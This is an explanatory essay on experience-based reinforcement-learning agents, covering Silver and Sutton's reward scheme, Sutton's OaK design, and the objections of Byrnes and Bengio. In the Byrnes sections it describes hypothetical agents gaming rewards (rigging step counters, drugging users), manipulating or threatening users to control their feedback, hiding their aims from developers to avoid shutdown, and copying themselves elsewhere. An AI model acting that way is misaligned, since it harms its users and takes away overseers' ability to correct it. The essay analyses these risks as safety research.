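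### One stream and two levels of reward

A chatbot usually carries little from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton's agent would have a single stream of actions and observations lasting years. A health assistant, for example, could read data from a user's wearable devices for months and learn which of its suggestions had worked. The agent would also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its possible actions. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change, and it would correct the model if the prediction was wrong. This would address most of Sutton's complaints about language models, because the agent would act, observe the results and change in response.

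The agent also needs a reward, which could be based on many measurements, including exam results, sales, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. But users want different things, so an agent that always pursued the same measurement would be a poor assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It would combine what the user has said and what the agent has measured into a single number.

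In their example, a user asks the agent to improve her fitness, and the reward depends on her heart rate, sleep and steps. To see how this might work, leave out heart rate and suppose the function starts as

reward = 1 × extra steps (thousands a day) + 1 × extra sleep (hours a night)

A long run every evening would add 6,000 steps but reduce the user's sleep by an hour, for a reward of 6 − 1 = 5. A walk at lunchtime would add 3,000 steps and half an hour of sleep, for a reward of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the agent recommends the run.

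After a month the user is exhausted and says so. A second learning process, at the upper level, adjusts the weights using her satisfaction as the standard. It detects that her ratings fall when her sleep does, and raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 4. The run now scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the walk 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent switches to the walk. The user gave only a few ratings, while her devices supplied thousands of readings. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way. The user judged the plan by how she felt after following it for a month, whereas a rater in RLHF would have judged the advice before anyone followed it.

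### The risks and benefits they list

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience would increase some risks. Agents could take people's jobs. An agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that stops reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand.

They also see three safety benefits. First, the agent could adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and could stop if it noticed that its behaviour was upsetting someone. Second, people could correct a bad reward function gradually. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the function could be changed before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. Third, the time needed for physical experience may limit how fast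 AI can improve itself. A new drug, for example, still needs trials.

The last benefit is weakest where an agent can learn without touching the physical world. AlphaProof, for example, could practise proofs without waiting for laboratory results. When an agent does act in the physical world, its mistakes can do serious damage. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel at which the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an RL system control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. One error could send the beam into a wall and melt the pipe. Silver, who was also on the panel, said RL belongs where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them to avoid big ones. This advice is sensible but hard to follow with an agent that pursues a goal for years, because its designers would have to know in advance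 which mistakes will stay small.

### An agent that sets its own problems

Sutton's own design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until you reach it. Knowledge is what the agent predicts will happen if it follows an option. In his MIT lecture, The Tech reports, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, and voiced the problems the baby seemed to be setting itself, such as how to make a toy's sound happen again. An OaK agent would do something similar:

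1. It constructs a feature, meaning something it can detect, such as the sound of a rattle.
2. It sets itself the sub-problem of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the sub-problem, such as pulling a string until the rattle sounds.
4. It learns to predict where the option leads and what reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with these predictions.

New features can build on old ones, so the agent could progress from muscle movements to something like catching a flight. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton adds that every component keeps learning.

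The sub-problems do not replace the main reward. In a 2023 paper, Sutton and colleagues proposed scoring an attempt at a sub-problem roughly as follows:

score = reward collected on the way + estimated value of the final situation + bonus for the feature

Suppose the bonus for the rattle is 2, but the string is also tied to a lamp that would fall on the baby, which carries a penalty of 5. Pulling the string would score −3, so the agent would leave it alone.

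An agent could clearly have goals of its own in this sense, because nobody would have chosen the rattle, even though somebody still chose the main reward. This also makes alignment harder in a new way, since people could inspect the main reward without knowing which sub-goals the agent had adopted. An agent might keep pursuing a sub-goal after it stopped being useful, as GPT-OSS-20B did with the key in the maze.

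OaK is still mostly a plan. Sutton told his MIT audience that he has no large-scale examples mainly because OaK needs reliable continual learning, which researchers have wanted for 40 years. Ordinary networks either forget old knowledge or gradually lose the ability to learn. In an interview for Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he described two remedies. One gives each weight its own learned step size, so most weights barely move when the network learns something new. The other, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, because normal training uses up the variety a network starts with.

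Sutton also said in the interview, with some hesitation, that nobody has built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped build, did this for board games and Atari games in 2019. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, made the narrower and more defensible claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

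On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that the company is in Toronto and that it eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events happen while using only 20 watts. Javed concedes that with current technology the memory alone would probably use more than that. The founders plan to start with a few people.

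When asked about his greatest ambition, Sutton described a mind that keeps its knowledge coherent while all of it can change, without "drifting off into crazy land". He was talking about knowledge, but an agent that never stops learning would need the same stability in its goals.

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a "superlearner" that uses no pretraining or imitation and learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it was worth $5 billion and had given six new recruits, some of them from Google DeepMind, the title of cofounder, according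 to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

This is stricter than the 2025 paper, which presented AlphaProof as an example to follow even though it began with human proofs. It also seems to depend on simulation, which Sutton distrusts. He told Sequoia's interviewers that any simulation is microscopic next to the real world. A purpose-built world is safer in one way, because the agent's early mistakes stay inside it. But an agent that has never imitated people would not have learned decency by copying them.

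### Why Byrnes expects a callous agent

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he does not think they know how to make it safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their reward scheme would produce an agent that cooperates with people only while doing so benefits it.

Byrnes begins with ways to earn the reward that the user would hate. The agent could attach her step counter to a paint shaker, or drug her so that she sleeps longer. Suppose doing both adds 50,000 steps and three hours of sleep. With weights of 1 per thousand steps and 4 per hour of sleep, the agent earns 50 + 12 = 62, compared with 5 for the lunchtime walk. Adjusting the weights does not help, because cheating scores higher than the walk on both measurements and therefore wins with any positive weights. Byrnes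 imagines a reward function that can weigh a hundred such measurements, and calls the set of possible functions a "100-dimensional snake pit".

The user would complain, and her complaints could count against the reward, but then the agent gains by influencing what she reports. Even in the innocent version of the example, the agent has a motive to do this. If it judges the future by its present weights, a complaint that moves it from the run to the walk loses it 1.5 a day, so it would prefer her not to complain. If it cares about whatever reward arrives, it would like her to be pleased by something easy to fake. It could threaten her, flatter her or tamper with the feedback channel.

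Byrnes argues that observing people, even for years, would not by itself make an agent care about them. In his example of the man queuing for ice cream, an observer learns facts but gets no reason to join the queue. Learning what others feel does not create concern for them either, since hunters work out what an animal wants and fears in order to kill it. Most people have social instincts that make another person's distress matter to them, and language models copy people who have those instincts. An agent trained only on step counts and satisfaction scores would have neither source of concern. Byrnes says that if such an agent got more reward by cooperating in 95% of situations, we should not expect it to cooperate in the other 5%.

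Developers today deal with such problems by training an agent, seeing what it does, and changing the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result. For instance, when a boat in a racing game scored points by spinning in circles, they could reward it for passing waypoints instead. Byrnes expects this approach to work for quite a while and then fail suddenly. An agent that plans well allows for obstacles, much as somebody who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. Once it can foresee that developers will shut it down or alter it if they discover its aims, hiding those aims becomes part of a good plan. A few clumsy attempts at deception might give warning first, but he thinks developers would patch those too and believe they had solved the problem.

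Training also corrects a plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the agent planned to copy itself to another computer. In the agents Byrnes has in mind, a learned value function determines whether a plan looks good, and the reward updates that function later. He compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to see taking it as bad, even though their brains would reward it. Some alcoholics even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. We admire this in people, but in an agent it means that its values could differ from the reward its designers wrote, and that it might act to keep them different.

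### How strong the objection is

Byrnes quotes Silver's discussion of the paperclip problem on a DeepMind podcast. Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human wellbeing would respond to people's distress as soon as it began making too many paperclips. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. His reply is a good one for an agent that cannot control what people report or hide what it is doing, but it does not answer Byrnes's objection, which is about an agent that can do both.

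A better reward function might help more. Silver and Sutton's is a neural network, so it could be a language model trained on text about doctors, cheats and kidnappers. Such a model would give the paint shaker a low score even if nobody had foreseen it. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that even base models have learned a good deal about what people would call harmful. The agent would then learn from experience how to meet a standard that the reward model had learned by imitation.

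Byrnes thinks an agent that searches hard enough will eventually find plans that fool any fixed judge. If developers limit the search to prevent this, he expects the judge to become too weak to correct the agent after it has drifted. His argument is plausible when the agent is much more capable than the judge. Developers could keep improving the judge as well, but then they would have to make sure the improvements preserved its standards.

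A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a system that cheats is not very useful. Byrnes largely agreed about the near future, and predicted in 2025 that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without any new ideas. Both he and his critics would therefore expect the low rates of cheating that Gray Swan measured in some models in December 2026, so those results do not favor either side.

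Designers could also reward the agent only for near-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this would reduce the agent's incentive to seize control, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. That loss might be acceptable for a fitness assistant, which could do a lot of good one week at a time. It would matter much more for an agent meant to spend ten years developing a new material.

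### Byrnes's dilemma

These arguments concern agents that learn without imitating people. Byrnes extends them to language models in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He asks how an AI could do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years or inventing a new science. Random actions would never achieve it, and he thinks there are only two ways an AI could find the right ones in practice. Either it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, or it copies people who already know what to do.

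He argues that searching for outcomes tends to make an agent ruthless, because the search uses any means available. Aiming to make a person happy becomes aiming to maximise the chance that she is happy, which the agent might do by drugging her. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Copying people avoids this, because they are mostly not ruthless.

This is why Byrnes thinks language models will either keep imitating and never go far beyond human knowledge, or go further by pursuing outcomes and lose the kindness they copied. He expects the first, but thinks somebody will then build another kind of AI that does go further. He thinks both cases end badly unless somebody invents a new technique.

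Byrnes cites people as evidence that copying is not enough. Our ancestors had brains much like ours and no training data about writing, metallurgy or calculus, yet they invented all three. People are also the obvious counterexample to the claim that pursuing outcomes makes an agent ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody knows how to give an AI the equivalent.

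Developers trained the language models that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026 by imitation and then heavily on results, so these models combine the two explanations. They have gone beyond what people knew, at least in mathematics, and some of the leading models rarely cheat when tested. This counts against the idea that any training on results quickly destroys a character learned by imitation. The evidence is not conclusive, because proving a theorem somebody has already stated is a narrower task than building a new science, and Byrnes says he is quite happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips.

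### The sealed box

Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in the comments to explain what he thinks language models lack. He imagined sealing millions of them in a box with a simulated world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asked whether they would have made the kind of progress that people made between 30,000 BC and today, inventing new fields and then others that build on them.

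Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. They could keep their new sciences as text in their context, but he doubts that they could handle centuries of connected ideas that were nowhere in their weights. A commenter asked whether clever people who could remember only the last hour might manage it by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thought not, because if each person had an hour with the notes and was then replaced, nobody would have time to learn linear algebra well enough to add to it.

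The alternative is for the models' weights to keep changing, and then there has to be a way to choose which new ideas to train on. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, he expects errors to accumulate until the system goes badly wrong. So the selection needs some ground truth, which he thinks amounts to an objective for the system to maximise. Meanwhile, the original human text becomes a shrinking share of the training material. If each simulated century added as much material as the models started with, human text would be half of the total after one century and 1% after 99.

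One weak point in the argument is the step from ground truth to an objective. A proof checker or an experiment can show a model that an idea is false without giving it a new desire. A commenter similarly pointed out that people learn a lot just from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the ruthless pursuit of a goal. Byrnes replied that surprise corrects beliefs but does not determine what to do in a situation nobody has met before. That is true, but a desire the model already has could determine what it does. The danger comes from selection that rewards the model for its actions, and Byrnes has not shown that every workable form of selection must change the model's motives.

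Early training data can also keep a large influence after it has become a small share of the total, if it shaped what the learner did afterwards. This weakens the argument from dilution. A fifty-year-old physicist learned most of her physics after childhood, but she may still have the honesty her parents taught her. Byrnes could answer that her social instincts have rewarded her honesty ever since, and that the box has nothing like those instincts unless its builders put them there.

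### Could a good character last?

The commenter who had raised the point about surprise thought its builders could do this by giving the model a good character first, then mixing more character training into everything it learned later. The model could also check its own conduct against its existing values, much as people working hard towards a promotion may notice that it is making them neglect their friends. The commenter thought this had a more than 50% chance of producing decent AI systems, but was less confident about superintelligence.

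Byrnes found the idea interesting but thinks it depends on the model staying close to human text. In his view, character training of the kind Anthropic bases on its constitution works because people who say they will be honest usually go on to say honest things. If everyone on the internet lied immediately after promising honesty, training a model to promise honesty would produce a model that lies. So the further continual learning takes a model from its pretrained state, the less reason we have to expect such training to work.

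The evidence favours the commenter for the amounts of training tried so far. Kutasov and colleagues reported that the benefits of teaching a model about good character lasted through later RL, and Marks and colleagues did not notice models losing their human-like character as the amount of RL grew in 2025. We can infer little from either finding about a system that has spent the equivalent of centuries training on its own discoveries. A useful experiment would extend training far beyond current amounts and measure, at intervals, the model's character and how much new character training it takes to restore it.

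### A predictor without goals

If pursuing outcomes is the source of the danger, one option is to build a system that only predicts. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 paper under the name "Scientist AI", and Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. The system would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each of them is. The other uses those theories to answer questions:

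P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose a health agent is about to give its user a sleeping pill. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, is that the pill has a 1% chance of hurting her. The other, with a probability of 0.3, is that it reacts badly with her other medicine and has a 40% chance of hurting her. The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. Relying only on the more likely theory would give an estimate of 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such averaged estimates in a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is above a set limit.

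A base model predicts what people write, so its output reads like the writing of people who want things. A Scientist AI would instead treat a statement as an event to explain. If somebody wrote "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the system would try to explain why they wrote it and separately estimate whether the claim is true. This is close to what Sutton says language models cannot do, though the system would have no goal beyond accuracy.

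The proposal is more promising as a check on other systems than as a replacement for them. Anybody could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some result and then carrying out the answer. Its predictions can also affect the world, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one, so its designers must ensure that training never rewards it for making its predictions come true. Byrnes would add that discovering things involves choices, if only about what to think about next, and that prediction alone does not make those choices. People could make some of them, such as which experiments to run, but this would be slower.

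### Social drives by design

Byrnes is looking for a reward function that would make an agent care about people for their own sake. He reasons that something in the human brain must do this, since more than 95% of people have such drives, and that engineers might copy it if they understood it. He suspects that the human version depends on what a person is thinking as well as on what she does. A reward based on behaviour alone can punish a lie only if somebody catches it, so the agent learns to avoid being caught. If the reward also depended on the agent's thoughts, it could make the intention to deceive unpleasant in itself.

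Byrnes says he does not yet know how to do this. A reward based on reading the agent's thoughts could also teach it to think in ways the reading misses. Even success would only make the agent somewhat like a person. One commenter on his essay did not find that very reassuring, because people have made many mistakes that later generations were able to correct, and a superintelligence might leave no such opportunity. Byrnes calls the approach possibly the least bad plan available. Its advantage over imitation is that the drives would keep operating as the agent learned, as the physicist's do.

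### Sutton's case against control

Sutton does not think we should aim to control AI's goals. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) compares the politics of AI with the politics of people, and says that in both we should seek decentralised cooperation and avoid centralised control based on fear or safety. He regards AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and thinks we should embrace it with courage and pride. In his interview with Patel, he argued that power will pass to digital or augmented minds because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources. When Sequoia's interviewers asked whether success for Oak Lab would make humans irrelevant, he said it would make the world more exciting for them.

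Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AI systems, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto unfamiliar others. Byrnes points out that Sutton himself reasons about how future agents will learn, so he can hardly object when others reason about what those agents will want. Cooperation is also not always the most profitable choice for the stronger side. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but often gained more by taking their land. Byrnes also thinks Sutton overlooks the options between building superintelligence as fast as possible and banning it forever under a world dictatorship, such as building it only after finding out how to make it treat people well.

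Sutton has a point about decentralising control of AI. Several commenters on Byrnes's 2026 essay, who are far more worried than Sutton about superintelligence, also said they would not trust a company or a government to choose its goals. But decentralisation does not remove the need to choose those goals well. In Sutton's designs, somebody has to write the reward before the agent can learn anything, and he calls that choice arbitrary. If a thousand groups each build an agent, each group has to make that choice, and Byrnes's objection applies every time.
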